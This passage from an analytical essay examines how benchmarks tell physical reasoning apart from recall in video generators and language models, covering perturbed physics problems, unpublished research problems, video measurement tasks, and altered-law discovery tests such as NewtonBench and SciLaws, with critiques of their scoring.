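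The candle that appeared beside the burning match is harder to interpret. Runway Gen 3 may have no rule that water puts out a flame, or a stronger association between matches and candles may have overridden that rule. Motamed and colleagues saw something similar when Lumiere received a clip of a red pool table and immediately turned it green, the usual colour. The change breaks no law of mechanics, but it resembles the error in which blue balls turned into squares. Such mistakes are good evidence that a model tends to generate familiar scenes, but much weaker evidence that it lacks any particular law.

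Kang and colleagues used generators that worked on compressed video, and they ruled out the compression as a source of visual errors by confirming that it could reproduce correct clips accurately. Their measure of velocity also ignored a ball's appearance. The errors at unfamiliar speeds are therefore much better evidence that a generator hasn't learned a physical law than a distorted object in a commercial generator's clip would be.

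With other generators, the pattern of errors could show what rule, if any, the model follows. Suppose a model generates a hundred clips of balls falling from heights h and 4h. If the ratio of the fall times scatters around 1:2, the model probably has something like the right rule but applies it imprecisely. If the ratio clusters around 1:4, objects in its videos fall at constant speed, and if it clusters around 1:1, fall time in its videos doesn't depend on height. Principia's score can't distinguish these cases because it records only the size of an error, not its direction. Publishing the measured ratios would solve this without extra work.

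Testers can also avoid the drawing altogether by using surprise scores or probes, though both have problems of their own.

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with a law because its video is correct. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, it's unclear whether the model has worked out the motion or is only following a prompt that says the apple falls. Making a prompt less ambiguous can worsen this problem. One original Physics-IQ prompt had a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe "towards" a rubber duck, and in one generated clip the ball stopped on the way. The version by Rädsch and colleagues says that the ball hits the duck, which removes an ambiguity about the ball's speed but also reveals part of the outcome. Relational tests are less prone to this problem, because a prompt can say that two balls fall without revealing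 that one of them takes twice as long.

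## Physics questions whose surface is changed

A language model can answer a physics question in words, so poor drawing ability doesn't affect the result. But if the question or a close copy was in its training data, the model may have recalled the answer instead of reasoning from the physical law.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NICE FACT*, express the difficulty as a sum:

P(correct) = P(R) + P(not R) × P(G | not R),

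where R means that the model reasons properly from the law and G means that it reaches the right answer some other way. A score of 80% fits a model that reasons properly on 80% of the questions and gets the rest wrong. It also fits a model that reasons properly on 20% and recalls or guesses the answers to three-quarters of the rest, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. An exam score gives only the total. To learn more, testers try to make recall and guessing fail while leaving the physics alone.

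### One problem in five versions

The simplest method is to change the question but keep the physical law it tests. For example, a car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a stops after a distance d = v²/(2a).

| Change | Question | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A car at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s². How far does it travel before it stops? | 40 m | – |
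| Numbers | The car starts at 30 m/s. | 90 m | 60 m, from scaling distance with speed |
| Wording | A tram at 72 km/h loses 5 m/s of speed every second. | 40 m | 518 m, from using 72 as the speed in m/s |
| Irrelevant detail | The car has a mass of 1,200 kg. | 40 m | Any answer that depends on the mass |
| Relevant detail | The driver takes half a second to react. | 50 m | 40 m, from ignoring the delay |

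The wrong answers are more informative than the number of mistakes. A model that gives 40 m for the car at 30 m/s has probably recalled the original solution, while one that gives 60 m used the wrong rule and one that gives 89 m probably made an arithmetic error. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at graded strengths, to 100 school mathematics problems and records how each model fails as well as how often.

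Changing the numbers can also change the physics. Suppose a question asks how far a car travels in 3 seconds if it starts at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². The formula vt − ½at² gives 37.5 m. For 6 seconds it gives 30 m, but the car stops after 4 seconds, having travelled 40 m. A program that makes new versions by putting new numbers into the old formula would list 30 m as the answer and mark 40 m wrong.

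### How far scores fall

The method became well known through GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues made in 2024 from grade-school mathematics problems. According to *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GSM-Symbolic varies the wording and numbers but keeps the logic, and two harder versions add one or two steps of reasoning. Every model *MathRobust-LV* tested did worse than on the original problems. Lower scores on the harder versions are weak evidence of recall, though, because an extra step makes a problem harder for anyone.

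Irrelevant details can cause problems even for models that reason at length. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) shows OpenAI's o3 trying to use an irrelevant sentence containing numbers in its solution to a mathematics problem. The model may have learned to do this from exams, where nearly every number in a question matters.

For *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) took 100 moderately difficult physics problems from sources such as textbooks and exam papers, reworded them, and made three variants of each with different numbers. A model got credit only if it solved every variant of a problem. Across 15 models, the score fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 75% to 53%, o3 from 79% to 51%, and GPT-4.1 from 70% to 51%.

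Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on superficial pattern matching, but the scoring rule, which requires a model to solve all three variants of a problem, would produce a large drop even without any recall. A model that had memorised nothing might always solve 32% of the problems, solve another 62% seven times out of ten, and never solve the other 6%. On the original questions it would score 0.32 + 0.62 × 0.7, or about 75%. Its chance of solving all three variants of an unreliable problem would be 0.7³ = 0.343, so its score on the variants would be 0.32 + 0.62 × 0.343, or about 53%. These are Gemini's two scores. A simple control would be to ask each original question three times and give credit only for three right answers. Any further drop on the variants would then be due to the new numbers.

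The drop can be much smaller when the scoring is less strict. In *EngiBench* (2025), small changes of wording or numbers lowered the average accuracy on the easiest level of engineering problems from 82.9% to 81.5%. Supplying the relevant formulas and constants raised it to 85.5%, and rewriting the problems as bare mathematics raised it to 89.4%. The models therefore lost more accuracy in turning the story into equations than from the changes in wording or numbers. In *AtmosSci-Bench* (2025), which covers atmospheric science, reasoning models coped well with numbers that had more digits, but their accuracy fell sharply and often unpredictably as the symbolic changes grew larger.

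*Position* (2025), a paper on what test scores can establish, recommends using surface changes to check whether a score is stable, not to recover a model's true ability. For each question, it compares performance on the original phrasing with the average over several natural rephrasings. A large difference means the score depends on the phrasing, but the cause could be recall, an ambiguous rephrasing or ordinary inconsistency.

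A small drop also doesn't show that a model understands the physics. Changing the numbers stops a model from repeating a memorised answer, but the model can still apply a memorised procedure. It can solve every version of the braking problem with different numbers if it has learned to put the speed and deceleration into v²/(2a), even if it couldn't say why the distance grows with the square of the speed.

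### The same concept in words and in grids

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger change by testing each concept in two very different forms. It covers 52 high-school physics concepts, such as gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light. The title refers to a well-known criticism that language models repeat words based on correlations without understanding them.

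In the verbal form, the model reads the Wikipedia definition of a concept, with the name and other words that would give it away removed, and picks the concept from four options. In the abstract form, it sees three pairs of small coloured grids, each showing a scene before and after a change, and again picks the concept from four options. For gravity, one pair shows an apple dropping from a tree, and a harder example shows a parabolic path. Annotators drew the "core" grids to illustrate the concepts. For the "associative" grids, they took puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test of finding rules from examples, and labelled them with the concepts that came to mind.

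| | Definitions in words | Core grids | Associative grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not given | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.3% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 95.0% | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o (grids as images) | not given | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o3-mini-high | not given | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not given | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The clearest case is GPT-3.5, which recognised almost every definition and wrote descriptions in which human judges found no factual errors, but did little or no better than guessing on the grids. Its ability to define a concept was almost no evidence that it could recognise an unfamiliar example of it.

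The grids may not measure only physics. Yu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could read them by asking it to describe 60 pairs, and it described 86.7% correctly. But each question contains three pairs, so if the errors are independent, the chance of reading all three correctly is 0.867³, or about 65%. Misreading could therefore account for part of the gap. They also found that training on grids didn't help, but they trained only two small models, both of which started near chance.

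DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the associative grids, which people found harder. Yu and colleagues found that R1 tended to work out an exact rule for turning the first grid into the second. This approach suits the puzzles from the corpus, which have exact rules, but not the core drawings, which mostly don't. A model can therefore fail because it looks for the wrong kind of answer. All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

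### Problems that nobody has published

Contamination is less of a worry if the problems are new. For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 physicists wrote 71 problems based on their own research. They compare the problems to warm-up exercises for a new graduate student. Each problem took more than 40 hours of expert work on average and comes with two to four simpler "checkpoint" questions, 190 in all. Zhu and colleagues published one problem with its solution and kept the answers to the other 70 private. Anyone can submit a model's answers to a server for marking, but only as a complete set and at most ten times a day.

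New problems can still have guessable answers, because physics results are often simple values such as 0, 1/2 or π. The physicists therefore chose quantities for which a plausible guess would be wrong. One checkpoint in the published problem involves two gates in a quantum computer, each of which prepares a pair of qubits, the computer's basic units, and causes an error with probability p. The task is to find the fidelity, which measures how closely the result matches the intended state. The correct answer is (1 − 12p/15)², because 3 of the 15 equally likely errors leave this particular state unchanged. The obvious guess is (1 − p)², the probability that no error occurs. At p = 0.01, the correct formula gives 0.9841 and the guess gives 0.9801. These values are close, but a program that compares formulas will accept only the correct one.

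In the first tests, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the highest average score, 5.7% over five runs, and no other model without tools scored above 2%. GPT-5's score rose to 10.6% when it could run code and to 12.6% when it could also search the web. Searching added little, so the answers were probably not available online. Artificial Analysis, an AI evaluation company, tests newer models through the same server, so readers can follow the scores over time.

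A high score on such problems would be strong evidence of reasoning, but a low score is hard to interpret. GPT-5 solved 15.3% of the checkpoints when it had to build on its own earlier answers, and 20.0% when it was given the correct answers to the preceding ones. So errors carried over from earlier steps explain only a small part of its failures. The rest could come from missing knowledge, a wrong method or a mistake in a long calculation, and the final answer doesn't show which.

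All-or-nothing marking also gives a nearly correct answer the same score as a completely wrong one. *PHYBench* (2025) gives partial credit with its EED score, which depends on how many edits would turn the submitted formula into the correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36.65% of the answers exactly right but had an EED score of 49.40. Relative to its size, the EED score varied less than accuracy did (3.47% against 5.38%). Because this variation shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, accuracy would need about (5.38/3.47)² = 2.4 times as many problems to be equally precise.

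A formula can look nearly right and be physically absurd. Swapping two letters in the pendulum formula T = 2π√(L/g) produces T = 2π√(g/L), which gives a result that isn't in units of time and makes longer pendulums swing faster. *PHYBench* acknowledges that its score checks neither the units nor the intermediate steps. Partial credit measures more finely how close the answers are, but it doesn't help separate reasoning from recall, because a half-remembered formula would also earn some.

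### Measuring the scene or recalling typical values

Questions about videos can use measurements that appear in no textbook. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) has 569 short videos with 3,355 questions about the size, speed or acceleration of moving objects. The model receives one real-world value and must work out another. Suppose a video shows a ball 40 pixels wide moving 200 pixels in a second, and the text gives the ball's width as 0.24 m. Each pixel then represents 0.006 m, so the ball's speed is 1.2 m/s.

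An answer's score is the percentage of ten error limits, ranging from 90% down to 5%, that it stays within. An answer that is 50% too high stays within four limits and scores 40. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1 averaged 53.1, the highest of 21 models, and people averaged 55.6. This comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because people had to estimate by eye, while a program that measured the pixels exactly could score far higher than either.

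To see whether the models were measuring or guessing, Li and colleagues reran 161 of the questions without the video. They also reran them with the video but multiplied the value in the text by factors between 0.001 and 700. If the ball's stated diameter changes from 0.24 m to 1.2 m, the right answer becomes 6 m/s.

| Model | Video and true value | True value, no video | Video and altered value |
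|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

The scores without the video are good evidence that the models guess from typical values. A model that can't see the ball can still score around 40 if its guesses are off by about half. Most of these models lost fewer than 18 points without the video, and ChatGPT-5 scored higher.

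The results with altered values are more mixed than Li and colleagues suggest. They write that most models' scores fell by 80% and the strongest model's by 70%, and conclude that the models mostly memorise. But in their table, ChatGPT-5.1 lost 73%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51% and the Qwen model 32%. A model that ignored the altered value would score far lower than any of these models did. If it kept answering 1.2 m/s when the right answer was 6 m/s, its error would be 80% and it would score 10. It would score 0 with each of the other nine factors, for an average of 1. The models scored 15 to 34, so they used the altered value at least some of the time.

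A model may ignore the altered value even if it understands the physics. At a factor of 700, the ball in the question is 168 metres across, and someone who understands the calculation perfectly might decide that the number is a misprint.

The weak point may be measurement, since a model that knows how to rescale will still go wrong if its first pixel count is wrong. Li and colleagues also split the task into four questions, which ask for the known length in pixels, the scale, the unknown quantity in pixels and its real value. This lowered most models' scores, and ChatGPT-5.1's fell from 56.1 to 27.7.

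### Choosing the formula

Lan and colleagues used the videos from QuantiPhy to examine the steps before the answer. They asked six open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, to choose which of five formulas each question required. All six had F1 scores below 40%. This score combines the share of a model's choices that were right with the share of the right formulas that it chose. If only one formula applied to each question, a model that always chose all five would score 33%, so the results could be little better than that.

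Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't comprehend physical laws. But the scores rose when they replaced each formula with its name, so the notation caused some of the difficulty. They suggest that models learn the names of concepts without learning how to apply them. When the researchers supplied the correct formulas, all six models gave more accurate final answers, which indicates that the choice of formula affects the result. None of the six is a frontier model, so the finding may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

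### Billiards and simulator code

*BilliardPhys-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on still images of a billiard table with seven balls. The image shows the cue ball's speed and direction, and the prompt states the rules for friction and collisions, so the model only has to apply them. It must predict which balls and walls the cue ball will hit, and where every ball will be after one to five seconds. GPT-5.5 had the best combined score, 73.6%, followed by GPT-5.4-Pro with 72.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged only 20% on collisions.

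GPT-5.4 scored 81% on the balls' positions in the first second of play but only 26% on collisions between balls. Wang and colleagues infer that some models produce plausible final positions without working out the events that lead to them. However, six of the seven balls start at rest, and few of them move within a second. If the score counts each ball separately, as the marking rule suggests, a model that copied those six starting positions and misplaced the cue ball would score 86% in any scene without a collision. The 81% is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.4 can predict motion.

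The collision scores are also puzzling. About half the scenes contain no collision, so a model that always answered "no" would be completely right on those, yet GPT-5.4 averaged only 16% over all time spans. Either the scoring differs from its description or many answers failed for some other reason. GPT-5.4-Pro, the same model with more reasoning, averaged 78%, which suggests that GPT-5.4 could have applied the rules but didn't work through the ball's path.

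*VisPhyWorld* (Liang, Ku and colleagues, 2026) has models write a program that recreates a scene from two video frames and continues the motion, so a tester can read the program and see which masses, speeds and forces it contains. People rated the videos from Gemini 3 Pro's programs highest, at 4.67 out of 5, and those from GPT-5's programs at 4.33. But these programs could use a physics engine, which supplies gravity and collisions, so the models had to provide only the objects and their properties. When the programs used drawing tools without a physics engine, objects often stayed still or passed through one another.

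The automatic measure of motion doesn't capture this difference. GPT-5's motion error was 31.1 with an engine and 30.1 without one. Liang and colleagues warn against using that measure alone. Their comparison of language models supports this warning, because the lowest motion error came from a version of Qwen3-VL-Plus that people rated at only 1.83.

### Better models and human mistakes

A defender of the models could reply that the best ones now solve most altered problems, and that people also do worse when a familiar question changes. The first claim has some support. The models in *EngiBench* still averaged 81.5% after small changes, GPT-5.4's collision score rose nearly fivefold with more reasoning, and many of the low scores come from older models.

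Comparing models with people matters because a drop in score may only mean that the new versions are harder. Zhang and colleagues report no human scores on their variants. If physics students lost 22 points under the same scoring rule, few would conclude that the students had memorised the original answers. On the videos in QuantiPhy, people did about as well as the best model. On the grids, however, people got about 90% of the core questions right and no model reached 55%. Human error can't explain that gap, though the difficulty of reading the grids might explain part of it.

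A model could answer every altered question correctly by recalling formulas. These questions about cars, pendulums and billiard balls all obey the real laws, and the training data contains the formulas for them, however much the numbers and wording change. A tester has to change the law itself to make a remembered formula give the wrong answer.

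## Recovering an equation that differs from the real law

An *altered law* is a real physical law that a tester has deliberately changed, for example by making gravity weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* stated the new rule in the prompt and required the models to reason with it. Other tests hide the rule from an agent, which here means a language model that can act over several rounds. The agent runs simulated experiments and submits the formula it infers from them.

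### How NewtonBench alters a law

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, started from twelve real laws, including Newton's law of gravitation, Coulomb's law for electric charges, Snell's law of refraction and the law of radioactive decay. They made the tasks in four steps:

1. Write the law as an *expression tree*, a diagram with variables and numbers at the ends of its branches and operations where the branches meet. For gravity, a power operation joins r and 2, multiplication joins G and the two masses, and division joins the results.
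2. Mutate the tree, by swapping an operation (such as addition for multiplication) or changing a number (such as an exponent). One or two mutations give an easy law, one or two more a medium one, and another one or two a hard one.
3. Repair the units. Newton's formula gives a force only if G is in m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². With r³ in place of r², the constant needs m⁴ kg⁻¹ s⁻², so its units change too. Otherwise an agent that knew the usual units of G could deduce an exponent of 2 without doing an experiment.
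4. Put the law into three systems. In the first, the agent chooses the inputs and sees the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is one link in a chain of equations, and the agent sees only what comes out at the end. The prompt gives the other equations.

Each of the twelve laws has nine altered versions, which makes 108 laws. In three systems each, they make 324 tasks.

### A session with inverse-cube gravity

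Suppose the hidden law is F = Km₁m₂/r³, with K = 0.004. An agent that measures the force directly could run five experiments. The last column gives the forces expected under Newton's law, scaled from the first result.

| Experiment | m₁ | m₂ | r | Force | Newton's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.8 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
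| 5 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The first experiment can't distinguish between exponents, because the agent doesn't know K. In the second, doubling the distance cuts the force to one eighth, whereas the real law would cut it to one quarter. The exponent is therefore log(0.8/0.1)/log 2 = 3. The third and fourth experiments show that the force is proportional to each mass. If the force depended on the sum of the masses, doubling m₁ would raise it by only a third. The fifth changes both masses and the distance at once, to check that the three effects multiply.

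An agent that ran all its experiments at the same distance could choose a value of K that made Newton's law fit every result, and then submit the wrong formula. The test therefore also assesses the agent's choice of experiments.

In the other two systems, the gravity tasks involve motion in a straight line or in an orbit, so the agent must work back from the motion to the force. For a circular orbit around a body of mass M, the inverse-cube law gives v²/r = KM/r³, so the period is T = 2πr²/√(KM). Doubling the radius therefore quadruples the period, whereas Kepler's third law would multiply it by 2.83. The agent has to derive a relation like this before it can infer the exponent from its data.

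The main score is *symbolic accuracy*, the share of tasks in which the submitted formula has the same form as the hidden law, even if the constants differ. A submission with K = 0.005 would pass, and one with r² would fail. A language model judges whether the forms match, and Zheng and colleagues report that it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time.

### The 2025 scores

Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models four times on each task. The table gives symbolic accuracy for five of them when they had no tool for running code.

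| Model | Easy law, measured directly | Hard law, measured directly | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 83.3% | 68.8% | 29.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 66.7% | 61.8% | 13.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.4% | 47.9% | 50.7% | 4.9% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.1% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

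A model that always submitted the textbook formula would score zero, so the better models' scores of around 90% on easy laws are strong evidence that they weren't just reciting it. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, mostly failed even on the easy laws.

Making the law stranger lowered GPT-5's score less than making the experiment more complicated. Its score fell 9 points from easy to hard laws when it could measure directly, and 24 points when the law stayed easy but the experiment moved from direct measurement to the complex system. Much of its difficulty therefore seems to be in inferring the law from the system's behavior, which is hard even when the law is familiar. The weaker models' scores also dropped sharply on hard laws that they could measure directly.

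That second loss is hard to interpret because, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, each extra mutation makes a law more complicated as well as less familiar. The natural control is a real law of equal complexity in the same system. If the models found the real law much more easily than the mutated one, recall would be the likely reason.

### Noise, and a tool that didn't help

Zheng and colleagues also tested one model, GPT-5-mini, on measurements with random errors added. The smallest level of noise, 0.0001, lowered its symbolic accuracy by 13–15%. More noise lowered it further, but the numerical error of the submitted formulas changed much less.

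The size of the first drop is surprising. If that noise level means errors of about 0.01% in each reading, an exponent estimated by doubling the distance would be off by only about 0.0002, which is far too little to confuse 3 with 2. The noise probably hurt because of how the model used the data. An agent that confirms its guesses by looking for exact matches can't do so when every number is slightly off.

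Giving the models a tool for running Python code raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.3% to 16.1%, but lowered GPT-5's from 72.9% to 69.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 48.3% to 37.6%. GPT-4.1 used the tool largely for arithmetic, while GPT-5-mini, which also got worse, used it mostly to fit functions. Zheng and colleagues think that the stronger models settled too early on a formula that fitted well enough.

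Suppose the hidden law is F = 1/r² + 1/r³, and the agent has measured 2 at r = 1 and 0.375 at r = 2. A fitting program could return F = 2/r^2.415, which has the wrong form but passes exactly through both points and is only 10% too low at r = 4. Zheng and colleagues support their explanation by counting words such as "alternatively" in the models' reasoning. These words became rarer in Gemini 2.5 Flash once it had the tool, but not in a Qwen model, and they call this evidence suggestive rather than causal. The loss for GPT-5 is also small enough that four runs leave some doubt about it.

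### Finding an exponent without physics

*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) reports 576 more NewtonBench trials. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, so we can't infer from the scores how the leading models of 2026 would do, but the scores do show how much the set-up matters. On medium-difficulty laws measured directly and without code, GPT-4.1 recovered 4 of 24 (17%). Zheng and colleagues had reported 1.4% for the same model at the same difficulty, but they tested three versions of each law instead of one.

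Mandve and Fernando's method also exposes a limit of the test. Taking logarithms of the inverse-cube law gives

log F = log K + log m₁ + log m₂ − 3 log r,

which is a straight-line relation. The first four experiments in the session above are enough to solve for K and all three exponents, and the fifth checks the answer. A short program can do this without any idea of what mass or distance is. Mandve and Fernando's software gave the agent a fit of this kind and planned its measurements, which raised GPT-4.1's score from 17% to 29%.

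So recovering an altered exponent rules out recall, but it isn't much evidence that a model understands gravity. It shows that the model can plan measurements and find the pattern in them. Laws that don't become straight lines in logarithms are harder to recover. In the real Malus's law, which gives the light passing through two polarising filters, the brightness depends on a squared cosine. The Bose–Einstein distribution, from quantum statistics, has an exponential in its denominator. Neither model recovered an altered version of either law in any of the 576 trials. Zheng and colleagues also found Bose–Einstein the hardest domain, with an average accuracy of 18.1%. They described it as the most obscure, but the shape of its formula may matter as much.

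### Controlling what the agent knows

NewtonBench's gravity tasks name the inputs m1, m2 and dist, so the agent can guess that the task involves gravity. PhysGym, a benchmark by Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2026), lets the tester control such prior knowledge. One version of a task might describe the experiment and name every quantity, while another might call the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃.

Combining this control with an altered law would make a sharper test. With a real law, meaningful variable names should help anyone who knows physics. With inverse-cube gravity, they still hint at which variables belong together, but they also wrongly suggest an exponent of 2. If a model recovers the altered law when the variables are called x₁, x₂ and x₃ but submits Newton's formula when they are called "mass" and "distance", it has relied on the formula it remembers over the data.

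Gravity-Bench, by Koblischke, Jang and colleagues (2025), tests whether agents can discover gravitational physics in a simulation, including some cases that depart from real physics. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe Gravity-Bench and NewtonBench as useful for studying active exploration, and set out to add real scientific data.

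### Real and parallel worlds

Huang and colleagues' benchmark, SciLaws, contains 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, each in two versions. In the real version, the model receives existing data and proposes a formula. In the parallel version, it starts with no data and queries a simulator that follows a hidden law. The hidden law is a published formula with new structure. For example, a law of earthquake shaking might have an extra term for the energy that waves lose with distance. Huang and colleagues match the simulator's constants and noise to the real data.

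They tested fourteen models and reported three scores, each out of 100. *Fit* measures how well the model's formula predicts real data that the model hasn't seen, and the best published formula gets 50. *Validity* is the share of constraints from the scientific literature that the model's formula satisfies. *Structure* measures how much of the hidden law the model recovers in the parallel version. Finding the published form earns 50, adding most of the new terms earns 75, and finding the complete law earns 100.

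| Model | Fit | Validity | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

The structure scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always submitted the published formula would score 50, higher than seven of the fourteen models did. GPT-6 scored clearly above 50 and recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of tasks, while GPT-4o-mini never recovered it.

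How well a formula fit the data was also a poor guide to whether it was valid. Huang and colleagues compared the formulas that pairs of models had submitted for the same real task. The better-fitting formula was also the more valid one in 53.6% of pairs, counting ties in validity as half, while chance would give 50%. The figure was 66.4% when the difference in fit was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one nuclear physics task, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

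The comparison between fit and structure is less clear. Models with better average fit also had better average structure scores (r = 0.83), but across GPT-6's individual tasks the correlation was only 0.06. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that good fit doesn't show that a model has found the right structure. However, the fit score comes from a formula for the real data, while the structure score comes from a different formula, for an invented law. A weak published formula makes it easy to get a good fit score and has no obvious effect on the structure score.

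### The Beer–Lambert law

Huang and colleagues tested whether the models could produce the formulas from memory by giving each one only a list of the variables and asking for the best published formula, five times per problem. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three attempts were right. All fourteen models recalled the formula for 11 problems, and none recalled it for 46.

In the parallel version, the models found the published form in 92% of attempts on the first group and 61% on the second, but they recovered the complete hidden law in only 12–13% of attempts on each. So memory helped them find the familiar part of a law but not the new part. The 61% rate suggests that they often worked out a formula they couldn't recall, though the parallel tasks also include scientific context that might have helped them recall it.

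The starkest case is the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a liquid absorbs light. Its usual form is A = εcl, where A is the absorbance, ε is a constant of the substance, c is the concentration and l is the light's path length. All fourteen models found this published form instead of the full hidden law.

The models seem to stop at the formula they know, but they could also miss an extra term because their experiments don't reveal it. Suppose the hidden law were A = εcl(1 − 0.1c). At c = 0.1, the extra factor lowers the absorbance by 1%, which noise could easily hide. At c = 2, it lowers the absorbance by 20%. An agent that tested only dilute solutions would miss it. The simulator doesn't guarantee that the new term is easy to detect, because Huang and colleagues limit the noise relative to the hidden law as a whole. When all fourteen models fail, it would help to know whether someone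 given the correct form could confirm it within the allowed number of queries.

A model that submits a wrong law may have tried a better one along the way. On the real tasks with a single set of constants, Huang and colleagues scored every formula a model tried. GPT-5.4-mini's best attempt scored an average of 0.14 higher than its final answer, on the scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03–0.04.

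### A near neighbour of a known law

One objection to all these tests is that an altered law still closely resembles a real one. An agent that recognises gravity can start from Newton's formula and try small changes instead of discovering a law from nothing. If the formula has eight places to change, with five alternatives at each, there are only 40 laws one change away and 700 laws two changes away. A computer could compare them all with the data in moments. The hidden laws in SciLaws may also be exactly the variations that a language model would think of, because AI agents proposed them and a judge then chose among the proposals partly for simplicity and plausibility.

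I think the objection is right about easy laws and weaker elsewhere. NewtonBench's hard laws differ from the originals by three to six mutations, and GPT-5 still recovered 83% of them when it could measure them directly. The hidden laws in SciLaws were designed to be close to known ones, yet most models missed most of them. Starting from a known law is also legitimate, since physicists often do it.

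Testers can also use laws that are more than small edits to textbook formulas. In one of the 14 altered scenes in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), two balls rise whenever they are close together. The benchmark also includes an unaltered scene to catch models that are biased toward reporting a new law. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) includes worlds with hidden variables, where the model isn't given a list of the quantities that matter.

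The objection is strongest when people treat these tests as practice for major discoveries. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity falls off as 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r^2, which would turn an orbit by about πδ radians in each revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions in a century, so δ would have to be about 0.00000016. Hall's law fitted Mercury, but the Moon's motion later ruled it out. The correct explanation came from Einstein's 1915 theory of general relativity, which explains gravity by the curvature of space and time. An agent that had learned to do well on NewtonBench might easily have accepted Hall's law.

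Shalyt and colleagues similarly distinguish finding new laws, such as Kepler's, from inventing new frameworks of principles or mathematics, such as general relativity. They say that no AI system has yet made a discovery of the second kind. They also point out that Einstein started from principles such as symmetry and only then looked for confirmation, so even a system that fit formulas to data perfectly would not reproduce what he did.

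### Withholding a law instead of altering it

Another way to prevent recall is to keep the real law but train the model only on texts written before its discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did. Shalyt and colleagues describe such a test, in which researchers give the model the observations available before relativity, along with consistency requirements, and see whether it invents principles like Einstein's. They mention the Machina Mirabilis project as a recent attempt.

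This test has the advantage that the right answer is a real and deep theory, not an edited formula, but it is harder to grade. A judge who knows relativity may read it into a vague remark about space and time, so the model would need to derive, from stated principles, a specific result such as the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's perihelion.

The published experiments with historical models are much more modest. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained the model in *Introducing talkie*, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Physicists had been writing about general relativity for fifteen years by then, so the model can't be used to answer Hassabis's question. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether it can come up with later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

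Levine and colleagues did test whether talkie could learn from examples to program in Python, which did not exist in 1930. It solved some problems, but every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward by five, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the decoder is also a single edit to the program talkie was given, so the near-neighbour objection applies here too.

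### Leaks from the future

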